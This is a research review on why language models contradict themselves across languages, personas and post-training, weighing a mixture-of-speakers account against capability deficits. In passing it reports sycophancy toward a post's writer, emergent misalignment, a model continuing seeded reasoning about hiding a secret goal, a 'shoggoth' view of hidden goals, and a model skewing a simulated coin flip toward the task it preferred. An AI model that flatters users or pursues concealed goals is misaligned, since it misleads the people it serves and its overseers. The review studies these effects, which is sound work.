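Newer commercial models also judge a post differently when they reply to the person who wrote it. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the same posts as independent evaluators and in replies to the writers. Some posts asked whether the writer had behaved badly. On these, all seven models more often sided with the writer only in the reply than only in the independent evaluation, even though the account of events was the same. The models could be imitating two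 speakers with different standards, or one Assistant that is more polite to people's faces. To find out which, an experimenter would have to keep the writer as the audience and change only who is giving the verdict.

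## The same question in different languages

The question about shaving means the same thing in Hindi as in English, but a model that imitates authors has to predict what people writing in Hindi would say. Translation is therefore a way to test the mixture-of-speakers account, but the test is flawed. Models learn from far more text in some languages than in others, so translation also affects how well they understand a question and how easily they retrieve the answer. It can also change the question's meaning. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2025) points out that a question in a well-known survey is about casual sex in the English version but about sex outside a formal relationship, such as marriage, in the Arabic version.

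Answers should vary by language under both accounts, but in different ways. If the mixture-of-speakers account is right, answers should move towards the opinions of people who write in the language of the question. If the capability-deficit account is right, answers should get worse in languages where the model has seen little text, and the changes need not resemble anyone's opinions.

### Measuring consistency apart from accuracy

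A model that always answers correctly gives the same answer in every language, so consistency tends to rise with accuracy. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023) tried to measure consistency separately from accuracy in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*. They had models rank about ten candidate answers to each of 6,792 factual questions (for Steve Jobs's employer, the candidates included Apple, Nintendo and the BBC). They then compared the rankings across 17 languages, whether or not the top answer was right.

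Their score for a question is

RankC = Σ wⱼ Pⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to e^(−j),

where Pⱼ is the share of the top j candidates that two languages have in common. The weights make the first choice matter most. Suppose there are three candidates for the capital of China. If the English ranking is Beijing, Shanghai, Tokyo and the Greek one is Shanghai, Beijing, Tokyo, the score is 0.33. If both languages put Beijing first and only the other two change places, it is 0.88.

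Two random orderings of ten candidates would score about 0.16 on average, and BLOOM-3b, an early multilingual model with 3 billion parameters, averaged only 0.25. Between the smallest and largest BLOOM models that Qi and colleagues compared, accuracy rose from 21% to 26%, but consistency rose by only two percentage points. When they edited a few new facts into a model in English, the facts carried over only to languages that already had high consistency with English. This makes it more likely that the score reflects shared knowledge and not just coincidence.

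RankC gives full credit to a model that makes the same mistake in two languages. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) avoids this by taking the claims that a model judges correctly in English and measuring how many it still judges correctly after translation. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is correct, and tests whether a new method increases agreement within those groups. Two correct answers nearly always agree, and a correct answer rarely agrees with a wrong one, so the result depends mostly on whether the model makes the same mistakes in both languages.

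When a model writes its own answers, comparing one answer per language does not separate real differences between languages from ordinary variation between samples. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) samples answers repeatedly in each language, translates them into English and compares the two distributions using the Jensen-Shannon distance. The square of that distance equals the I(G;V) term that Graham and colleagues use for movement between contexts. So variation within a language does not inflate it, except by chance in small samples. The four open models tested, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b, still gave unstable factual answers across languages.

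### Facts known mainly in one language

The clearest test of whether knowledge crosses between languages uses facts that a model probably learned in only one language, such as the fact that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt into German. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote 384 questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages, then translated each question into the other 11.

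Goldman and colleagues report two scores. The overall score is the share of all cases in which a model answers correctly in both the source language and the language of the question. The transfer score measures how often a model that knew a fact in the source language could also give it in another.

| Model | Overall | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 42% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 67% |
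| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3% | 24% |

For Gemini 2.0 Pro, transfer ranged from 24% between Portuguese and Japanese to 100% between German and Indonesian, and was generally higher between languages that share a script. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models scored higher overall at almost every step. Transfer mostly levelled off at 14 billion parameters, and a further fivefold increase in size added only about seven points. The largest models did better mainly because they knew more facts in the source language.

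These failures look like missing ability, but they could also come from imitating speakers who don't know the answers. Few people writing in Japanese know who dubs Brad Pitt in German, so a model imitating one of them would often get the question wrong. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash the source language, transfer rose from 62% to 70%. Giving it the article's title raised transfer to 76%, and including the article itself raised it to 96%. The model could therefore understand the question and express the answer once it had the information. But naming the source language might help either by making the fact easier to retrieve or by suggesting a better-informed speaker.

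### Right answers that disappear in the last layers

In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) looked inside LLaMA2-7B and the smallest BLOOM model to see whether the answer appears at any layer. They used the logit lens, which treats each layer's activations as if they were the final ones and converts them into a ranking of possible next tokens.

When LLaMA2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers favoured "Ottawa" in English, but it answered with the Chinese for "Toronto". Across many questions, the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible answers from about layer 12 to layer 28, both in English and in the language of the question. A wrong answer then overtook it in the last few layers, where the model switches into the language of the question.

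A change of speaker could in principle produce this pattern. The small models that Joshi and colleagues trained also computed the true answer before giving the false one that matched the author being imitated. But authors writing in Chinese and English don't really disagree about Canada's capital, so it is hard to see which speaker would give the wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues also partly repaired the problem. For each language, they fit one linear function from a late layer to the output, using questions the model had answered correctly, and then used this function in place of the last layers. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM. A single function for all facts in a language can improve the switch into that language, but it can hold little information about what different authors believe. The case for a deficit is strong here, although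 the repair removed only about one in six of LLaMA2's errors. The rest may have other causes, or the linear function may be too crude to fix them.

Both models are old and small, and current models may fail differently. *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?* (Ai, Ihsani and Kan, 2025) also reports a bottleneck at a particular layer in the multilingual models it examined, and promising results from changing activations as the model ran.

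### Political questions

People who write in different languages often disagree about politics, so the mixture-of-speakers account should do better here. In the largest recent test, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages, ten times each. Half of the statements favoured Russia and half favoured Ukraine. The score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian). Because of the subtraction, a tendency to agree with everything in a particular language would roughly cancel out.

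The models' answers favoured Ukraine in every language, with scores of −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian and −43 in Mandarin. Chupilkin then assigned scores to countries based on their official languages. These scores were more pro-Russian where more people viewed Russia favourably (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and less pro-Russian where governments had given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors).

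A mixture of speakers would produce these correlations, but poor understanding of some languages may also contribute. The least pro-Ukrainian score, −27, came from Sango, a language of the Central African Republic with little written text. A model that understood the statements poorly might give more neutral ratings, which would bring its score closer to zero and make it look relatively pro-Russian. Many of the strongest supporters of Ukraine are European countries whose languages have plenty of text, so this effect could strengthen the correlations. It can hardly explain the gap between Ukrainian and Russian, though, since models have plenty of text in Russian. The Russian score was also close to the average of −48 across countries, so Ukrainian was the outlier.

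Models sometimes reverse their stance between languages, which is a more serious incoherence than a difference in strength of agreement. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on seven disputes between countries with different languages, such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, using three paraphrases in each language. The models' stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases.

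Other evidence links such differences to particular authors. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that commercial models answer more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They attribute this to state influence over training text. As Chupilkin notes, they also found Chinese state-coordinated media in training datasets and showed that further pre-training on this material can shift a model's answers. This last result is more than a correlation, because the experimenters changed the model's training data.

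Differences between languages may also come from a developer's safeguards, not only from writers' habits or the model's ability. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites an earlier finding that Google's Bard refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. Safeguards are a more plausible cause of that gap than the habits of Russian writers.

Models also match local opinion much less closely on moral questions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) finds that models' verdicts on moral dilemmas change with the language, but that these verdicts are only sparsely and inconsistently associated with native speakers' moral values.

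### Do survey answers measure values at all?

Small changes in a survey's format can shift a model's answers by as much as people's answers differ between countries. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 opinion questions and either reversed the order of the options or switched between asking for an option's number and asking for its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts often exceeded 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human answers. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model seemed to resemble.

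This is a serious problem for claims that a model has the values of a particular country, but less so for comparisons that keep the format fixed across languages, because the format alone cannot create the difference. Format and language could still interact, for example if the order of the options matters more in a language the model handles poorly. Using several paraphrases in each language, as in the study of political disputes, gives some protection against this. Chupilkin found that dropping any one of the ten topics barely changed the ranking of countries, but this tests the choice of topics and not the format.

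Rigouts Terryn and Bulté noticed a different kind of instability that fits the mixture-of-speakers account well. When asked how important leisure time was in its life, GPT-4 sometimes chose "very important", which suits a human respondent, and sometimes "not at all important", with the explanation that an artificial intelligence does not need leisure. Other models did this too, so the researchers limited most of their analysis to prompts that asked for a human perspective.

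### Separating language from nationality

An experimenter can test why a model's answers differ between languages by varying the prompt's language and the speaker's stated nationality independently. If the model uses language as a cue about who is answering, its answers should differ less between languages once the prompt states the speaker's nationality. Stating a nationality should make little difference if the answers differ because the model handles some languages badly.

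In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment on 20 models, half Chinese and half American. They presented two surveys of moral values in English or Chinese, and told the model that it was Chinese, that it was American, or nothing about its nationality. They measured how closely its answers resembled those of real Chinese and American respondents using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns of answers and about 0 for unrelated ones.

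| Effect on similarity to a country's respondents | Moral Foundations Questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Survey in that country's language | +0.017 | +0.042 |
| Model told it is from that country | +0.014 | +0.038 |

The two effects were nearly the same size, and they roughly added together. The language still mattered when a nationality was stated, contrary to the simplest version of the mixture-of-speakers account. A more careful version allows for this, because "Chinese" describes over a billion people, and those who answer surveys in English may differ from those who answer in Chinese. Both effects were small. For comparison, when no nationality was stated, the models' similarity to Americans on the World Values Survey was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people.

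Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested ten models in 11 languages, using 63 survey questions. They compared a prompt in the local language, an English prompt asking for the perspective of, for example, a Turkish person, and a prompt that did both. Changing the language shifted the answers about as much as changing the stated culture, but changing the stated culture brought them closer to the country's real survey results. The combined prompt produced the most variation between countries, yet its answers matched the human ones no better than the English prompt's did. So at least some of the shift caused by language was unrelated to the values of the people who speak it.

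The results are just as mixed when the prompt specifies the speaker more narrowly. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) assigned models one of five Argentine political identities, such as Peronist or libertarian, and gave them a questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Mistral Large showed clear differences between languages without an identity, and those differences disappeared when it was given one, as the mixture-of-speakers account predicts. Qwen-2.5 showed the opposite pattern, with clear differences under four of the five identities but none without an identity.

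These designs assume that a model can imitate the nationality it is given. Khan and colleagues cast doubt on this. When they asked models to answer as people from 15 countries, the models' answers differed from human answers, on average, about six times as much as the countries' answers differed from one another. Optimizing the prompt reduced this to about twice as much.

One reason may be that models don't know how societies differ. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict how people in 90 societies rate everyday behavior, such as kissing or reading a newspaper in various situations. The predicted differences were less than half as large as the real ones, and their correlation with the real ones averaged only 0.23 to 0.33.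 Because the models were predicting other people's answers, the errors show that they lack knowledge of the speakers. A model that lacks this knowledge would imitate different nationalities too similarly, which would make its answers look more coherent.

For 16 of the societies, Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test in the local language. This removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model. To check whether the extra variation was accurate, they tested four societies in each of four languages. It matched the real differences better in only two of the four models. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were an especially clean comparison, because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the real difference between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

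Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three models personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, from users who said they were from different countries. Two other models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Switching from English to the user's language moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points towards collectivism and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points towards individualism, with no clear effect on GPT-5.4. If the models were imitating the same local authors, their advice should shift in the same direction. But the shifts are small, and neither is clearly significant after correcting for testing three models.

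### Whether scale and post-training narrow the gaps

Larger models know more facts in most languages, but the results from BLOOM and Qwen, neither of which is a recent family, suggest that the ability to carry a fact between languages improves more slowly. Training aimed directly at consistency can help. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. Supervised fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy on questions like those in the training set. A method called DCO improved consistency most, but the gains did not carry over when the models answered freely. A form of reinforcement learning that pooled rewards across languages did best on free answers and on languages absent from the training. It also appeared to make the model's internal processing less specialized by language, as one would expect if the original problem was a deficit.

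The evidence on values is less direct. Haslett and colleagues cite earlier work in which newer and larger models judged ethical dilemmas more consistently across languages, but Chupilkin's results show that differences between languages remain in models from 2026. Greater consistency may also come from giving everyone the same default answer. When Eriksson and colleagues named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to those they predicted for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. Post-training, the large share of English text in pre-training, or both could cause this lean toward American values. Haslett and colleagues found it in Chinese models too, and suggest that some of these may have learned it from the output of American models.

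## Base models compared with their post-trained versions

A base model can continue a text as almost any speaker, but after post-training it nearly always replies as the Assistant. If post-training leaves only one speaker, contradictions from switching speakers should disappear from ordinary chats. Researchers often call this narrowing "collapse", but the word covers three different changes, each of which would leave different contradictions.

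### Three meanings of collapse

Post-training could make one speaker far more likely and leave the others intact. It could erase the others, so that no prompt elicits them. Or it could create a new speaker who resembles nobody in the training text. All three could happen to some degree in the same model.

The earlier shaving example, with 30% folk authors and cues that favour them nine to one, shows the difference between rare speakers and erased ones. Suppose post-training either reduces the folk authors to 5% or removes them entirely. The share of true answers would then be:

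| Model | No cue | One folk cue | Two independent folk cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 72.5% | 35% | 22% |
| Folk authors made rare | 91% | 71% | 34% |
| Folk authors erased | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Without a cue, the two post-trained models are hard to tell apart. Strong cues bring back folk authors that have become rare, but not those that have been erased. Detecting a new speaker requires different evidence, such as answers or internal features that have no counterpart in the base model.

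Shanahan took an early position on this in 2022, arguing that a fine-tuned model is still a model of human text, only "slightly skewed".

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues developed a fuller version of this view in their persona selection model. They claim that during pre-training a model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. In a shorter statement of the theory, they place these refinements "roughly within the space of existing personas". The theory therefore mainly describes post-training as making one speaker more likely, while allowing that it may also build some of that speaker's character.

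A stricter version treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. As in Bayes' rule, speakers who would probably have written the approved reply become more likely, and others become less likely. If an informed author is three times as likely as a folk author to write each of ten approved replies, the odds in favour of the informed author rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The model could still write as the folk author, but would almost never do so without strong cues. Marks and colleagues think this version is too strong for the evidence.

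Some of the support comes from how models generalize beyond their training examples. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also wrote that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century author might. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior leads to bad behavior more broadly, in the same way. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on sentences stating that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were fine-tuned only on third-person stories about human characters, the Assistant took on some of the characters' traits.

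The Assistant also behaves in ways that its developers had no obvious reason to train. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used phrases like "our ancestors" and "our biology" to explain why humans crave sugar. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. A model drawing on characters from its training text would plausibly do both.

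Models' activations also provide evidence. Lu and colleagues found a direction in these activations that separates the Assistant from other characters. The direction already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional kinds of people. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took directions for four character traits from early checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and found that they still changed how strongly the post-trained version showed those traits. In *Whether, Not Which* (2026), classifiers recognized emotion equally well from the activations of base and instruction-tuned models.

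These results count against complete erasure, because directions learned before post-training still work afterwards. They don't show that the Assistant existed as a speaker beforehand, since a new character could be built from the same directions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes post-training as shaping the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. A character assembled this way could take some opinions from each speaker and so be less coherent than a single existing author, whose opinions usually fit together reasonably well. Marks and colleagues warn that features kept from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

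### Mistakes that no character would make

When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that the equation was correct, but told the user it was incorrect, then reversed its answer and apologized. People rarely contradict themselves like this about simple sums, and Marks and colleagues list the case as evidence that complicates their theory. They think the model has learned two incompatible things about the Assistant: that it answers no to simple yes-or-no arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and that it is knowledgeable. They compare the model to an actor with inconsistent stage directions.

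They treat other strange errors, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, as failures to portray the character well. They give a similar explanation for why meaningless strings of text can make a model comply with harmful requests. This is reasonable, but if humanlike behavior supports the theory and unhumanlike behavior reflects limited ability, few observations can count against it. The arithmetic case also shows that a single speaker can be incoherent, because the whole contradiction occurs in one reply by the Assistant.

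Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a system's goal-directed behavior comes from somewhere other than the Assistant. At one extreme, the underlying model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. They call this the shoggoth view, after a fictional monster. At the other extreme, the model has no goals of its own and runs characters like an operating system. On the router view, which lies in between, post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play, and that choice can serve a goal.

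They illustrate the router view with two characters, one who knows about events up to 2025 and one who knows only about those up to 2020. Suppose developers train the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to switch to the less informed character whenever the subject comes up. It would then seem not to know about the Olympics, even though it has the information and neither character is lying.

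The evidence doesn't settle this question. Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly write like base models. Given "Please write me a poem about cats" as plain text, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a computer file. But in a second test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they would flip a coin, then give it a harmless probability problem if the coin landed heads or ask it to plan a mass poisoning if it landed tails. The researchers had the model complete the user's message with the result of the flip, and it wrote heads 88% of the time and tails 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, the post-trained model favoured whichever result led to the task the Assistant preferred, while its base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

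The Assistant was not the speaker in that test, so post-training had changed what the model wrote for someone else, as well as making the Assistant more likely to speak. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or that the model itself may have acquired the Assistant's preferences. Some internal features appear only after post-training, though in one setting they made up less than 1% of the features.

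### Beliefs before and after post-training

If post-training produces a more coherent speaker, that speaker's beliefs should be more stable when other claims appear beside them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested this with truth probes, which are trained to recognize true statements. They sorted statements about cities, medicines and word meanings into those the model treated as true, false or neither. They then combined each belief P with every other statement x that the model did not treat as false, in the form "Given x, P". A belief's stability is the share of these combinations in which the probe's support for it stays above a threshold. A belief that Oslo is in Norway would be less stable in a model that did not treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as false.

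Twelve base models were compared with their instruction-tuned versions on the three subjects, using only the beliefs that both versions held. Average stability was higher after tuning in 28 of the 36 comparisons. The size of the difference varied a lot, and the 36 results aren't independent, because each pair of models appears three times.

A model could hold a false belief firmly whatever else it accepted, so stable beliefs need not be coherent. Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities for P, for x and for "Given x, P" followed the rules of a version of probability theory that allows statements to be neither true nor false. In the tuned models, at most 0.21% of the combinations did so exactly, but the typical adjustment needed to make them fit was small, at 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for word meanings. The base models needed only slightly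 larger adjustments, so post-training made little difference on this more direct measure of coherence.

A simpler test is to contradict a model in its prompt. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put false claims such as "London is the capital of France" before questions that the models could otherwise answer. They expressed 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, including as hearsay, as a command to remember and in the tone of someone talking to a child. They then asked each model whether the true answer was right and whether the false one was. They counted a model as following the context if it rejected the true answer and accepted the false one.

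Base models were generally at least as easy to sway as their tuned versions. In Qwen3-8B, however, the tuned version agreed with the false claims 18.1% more than the base version did. The base version of the smallest Llama model was easier to sway than its tuned version when the claim varied in certainty, but harder to sway when the claim cited a source.

Post-trained models may follow the prompt less because they are more confident and so harder to sway. Yao and colleagues found in their sycophancy tests that post-training made models much surer of their own answers. Du and colleagues suggest instead that tuning teaches models to pay more attention to instructions and examples in the prompt, but that seems an odd explanation for following the prompt less. Imitation may also contribute. A document that begins by placing London in France is probably a mistake, a joke or fiction, and a good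 predictor might continue it in the same way.

A sentence inserted before a question can change a model's answer even if it doesn't concern the question. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compared the base and tuned versions of three models on questions like "Which country is Tokyo in?" Each question followed a true statement about another place, a false statement about Tokyo or the model's own earlier answer. After a false statement, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79% to 22% in the base version and from 79% to 55% in the tuned version. Averaged over the three kinds of sentence, tuning reduced the loss of accuracy by 40% in Gemma 2, 67% in Mistral and 70% in Llama 3.1.

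Tuning had a less consistent effect on answers to questions about values. Liu and Chu inserted an opinion before each of 130 survey questions and checked whether the model's answer stayed on the same side. Averaged over their conditions, tuning raised the share of answers that stayed on the same side from 73% to 80% in Mistral, barely changed it in Llama 3.1 (73% to 74%) and lowered it from 77% to 71% in Gemma 2.

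The drop in Gemma 2 comes entirely from the conditions in which the inserted text was the model's own earlier answer. When that answer took the opposing side, for example, the base model agreed with it 87% of the time and the tuned version only 53%. When the inserted text was opinions on other questions, all three tuned models were somewhat more consistent on average than their base versions. A base model tends to repeat text already in its context, so agreement with its own previous answer may reflect copying rather than a settled view.

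Earlier work found less of a difference. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, October 2024) tested whether models that agreed that birds have wings and that a blackbird is a bird also agreed that blackbirds have wings. Mistral 7B and its instruction-tuned version were about equally accurate and equally coherent. However, the models are old, and a model that answered yes to every question would score perfectly on coherence.

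### Narrower opinions

Post-training most clearly affects the spread of a model's opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer with the answers people gave. Tuning with human feedback generally moved the models' opinions further from the public's. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden more than 99% approval, which few real groups of voters would do.

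That model leaned towards liberals but didn't match their answers well. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its similarity to self-described liberals was 0.72, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's earlier base model davinci. For people who called themselves very conservative, the scores were 0.66 and 0.77. Liberals disagree with one another, so a model that always gives one typical liberal answer doesn't match them as a group.

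Newer models show the same narrowing, but they have not lost the information about what people think. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy. In one task, a model answered repeatedly as a survey participant. In the other, it stated what share of people would choose each answer. For the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, the average errors were:

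| Version | Answering as participants | Stating the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Post-trained | 0.643 | 0.347 |

Guessing that every option is equally popular gives an error of 0.582. The post-trained model did worse than this when it played the participants, but much better when it described them. The base versions of all three models were better at playing participants. Base models shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. *SimBench* (2025) finds that base models predict human answers best where people disagree, while tuned models predict them best where people agree.

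The lost variety may not be easy to recover. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that general post-training removed half of the spread in models' survey answers, with little gain in accuracy. Further training on survey data raised accuracy but reduced the spread again. Answers for Western populations kept 70–87% of their spread, while answers for Nigeria kept 11%. A simple correction to the output raised Nigeria's figure only from 13% to 36%, which suggests that post-training had changed more than the final probabilities.

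*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on survey data has the opposite effect. With more than about 3,000 examples, the diversity of answers was within 10% of the human level for every combination of four models and three surveys. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 7B started with a much larger error than the base version (0.308 versus 0.173). Training both on survey data nearly eliminated the difference (0.109 versus 0.106), though a gap remained on a second set of questions (0.148 versus 0.121). The training target seems to matter, because a version trained to give only the most common answer did worse than one trained on the full distribution of answers.

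We would expect a quick recovery if the other speakers had become rare. But the survey data contain the recovered opinions, so training on those data could have taught them again. Prompts that restore a speaker without further training are better evidence that the speaker was still in the model.

### Characters who resemble one another

A post-trained model can play other characters on request, but the characters may be too similar. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight post-trained models on 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. Playing these personas, the models took a personality test, answered moral questions and wrote introductions. None of the models reproduced the variety of real people's answers to the personality test, and adding more personas hardly helped.

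The models that followed their instructions most closely exaggerated the personas' traits. In Qwen3-32B, personas assigned a high level of a personality trait differed from those assigned a low level by an average of 13.7 standard deviations, whereas personality researchers call a difference of 2 huge. In every model, a persona's politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in answers to the moral questions. A user who assigned these models different political identities would therefore see few contradictions on moral questions, partly because the models portrayed those identities poorly.

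Extra training for role-play made the narrowing worse in both model families that Xiao and colleagues examined. One version of Llama 3.1 8B chose the middle option for 84% of its answers to the personality test. But it used a wider range of answers to the moral questions than any other model, so narrowing on one task doesn't imply narrowing on another. The researchers tested no base models, so they can't tell how much of the narrowing began in post-training.

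Fiction shows a similar loss of variety. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" written by base models and their tuned versions. The tuned models' stories were much more alike in meaning, and larger tuned models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. Two different stories don't contradict each other, so we can learn little about coherence from this loss of variety.

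### Confident answers that conflict

Grief-Albert and colleagues offer two explanations for the narrowing. The Assistant may be playing every participant, so that all the answers come from one character's idea of other people. Or post-training may concentrate probability on the most likely answers, without involving any structure of speakers. The two explanations have different implications for coherence.

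Suppose three equally common kinds of author, A, B and C, disagree about shaving, and each has a consistent set of beliefs:

| Claim | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaving irritates hair follicles | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Irritated follicles grow thicker hair | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shaving makes hair grow back thicker | Yes | No | No | No |

A base model that reproduces this mixture answers yes to the three claims 67%, 67% and 33% of the time. A single uncertain agent could coherently hold those probabilities. If post-training raises the probability of the most common answer to each question to 99%, the model assigns a 99% probability to the claim that shaving irritates follicles and 99% to the claim that irritated follicles grow thicker hair. To be coherent, it would have to assign at least 98% to the claim that shaving thickens hair, but it assigns 1%.

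Resampling each question would miss the problem and suggest a large improvement, because disagreement on each question falls from 0.64 to about 0.06 on Graham and colleagues' entropy measure. Comparing answers across questions is the only way to detect the contradiction. Selecting author A, B or C would have reduced the disagreement just as much and kept the answers consistent.

Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 and other models that were liberal on most topics expressed conservative views on religion. This isn't a contradiction, since plenty of people combine such views. But it shows that a model can be nearly certain of each answer without all its answers matching those of one recognizable group.

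### How prompt format affects the comparison

Researchers have to format a prompt so that a base model will answer a question, and the format also suggests who is speaking. An interview transcript suggests an ordinary member of the public, while an exam paper suggests someone who knows the material. On the mixture-of-speakers account, there is no neutral format that reveals what the base model itself believes.

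Grief-Albert and colleagues gave the base models an interview transcript and instructed the post-trained ones to simulate a participant. These different prompts may explain part of the difference in variety, though a separate test based on answer probabilities supported the main findings. Dies and colleagues also challenged each model's beliefs, using a chat format for the post-trained models and a plain transcript for the base ones. In the post-trained models, less stable beliefs usually changed more when challenged, but this link was weaker in the base models. The researchers suspect that the task did not suit models without chat training.

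Using the same prompt for both versions can also bias the comparison against the base model. In Liu and Chu's experiment, a true statement about another place reduced the Gemma 2 base model's accuracy from 57% to 8%. A false statement about the right place caused a smaller drop. The base model had probably stopped treating the text as a question to answer, and such failures would exaggerate the benefit of tuning. Du and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding replies other than yes or no and keeping only facts that each model knew, but the base and tuned versions may therefore have been compared on different questions.

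Measurements of opinion are especially fragile because a survey's format can shift a model's answers, as it did in tests by Khan and colleagues. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that models tuned on human feedback can have poorly calibrated probabilities, so inferring opinions from those probabilities may make a model seem more one-sided than its written answers would.

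The choice of base model also matters. Olmo 3's base versions had already trained on instruction data, which may make the effect of post-training look smaller than it is. The coin-flip test avoids some of these problems by giving both versions the same text, but this puts the post-trained model, rather than the base model, in an unfamiliar situation, because its post-training consisted almost entirely of writing the Assistant's replies.

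## What a model represents as true while it plays a role

When a model imitating a forum user writes that shaving thickens hair, its answer doesn't show whether the model still represents the claim as false internally. One way to check is with truth probes, the classifiers that Dies and colleagues used to measure how stable beliefs are.

### How a truth probe works

To build a probe, researchers collect short, undisputed statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and false ones like them. They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer when the model reaches the last token, by which point it has processed the whole sentence. They then fit a logistic regression, which assigns a weight to each of the several thousand activation values. The score of a new statement is

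score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, often called a truth direction. On statements like those in the training data, the score estimates the log-odds that the statement is true, so 0 means even odds and 2 means about 88%. On other statements, it shows only how far the activations resemble those of the true training examples.

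The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0.

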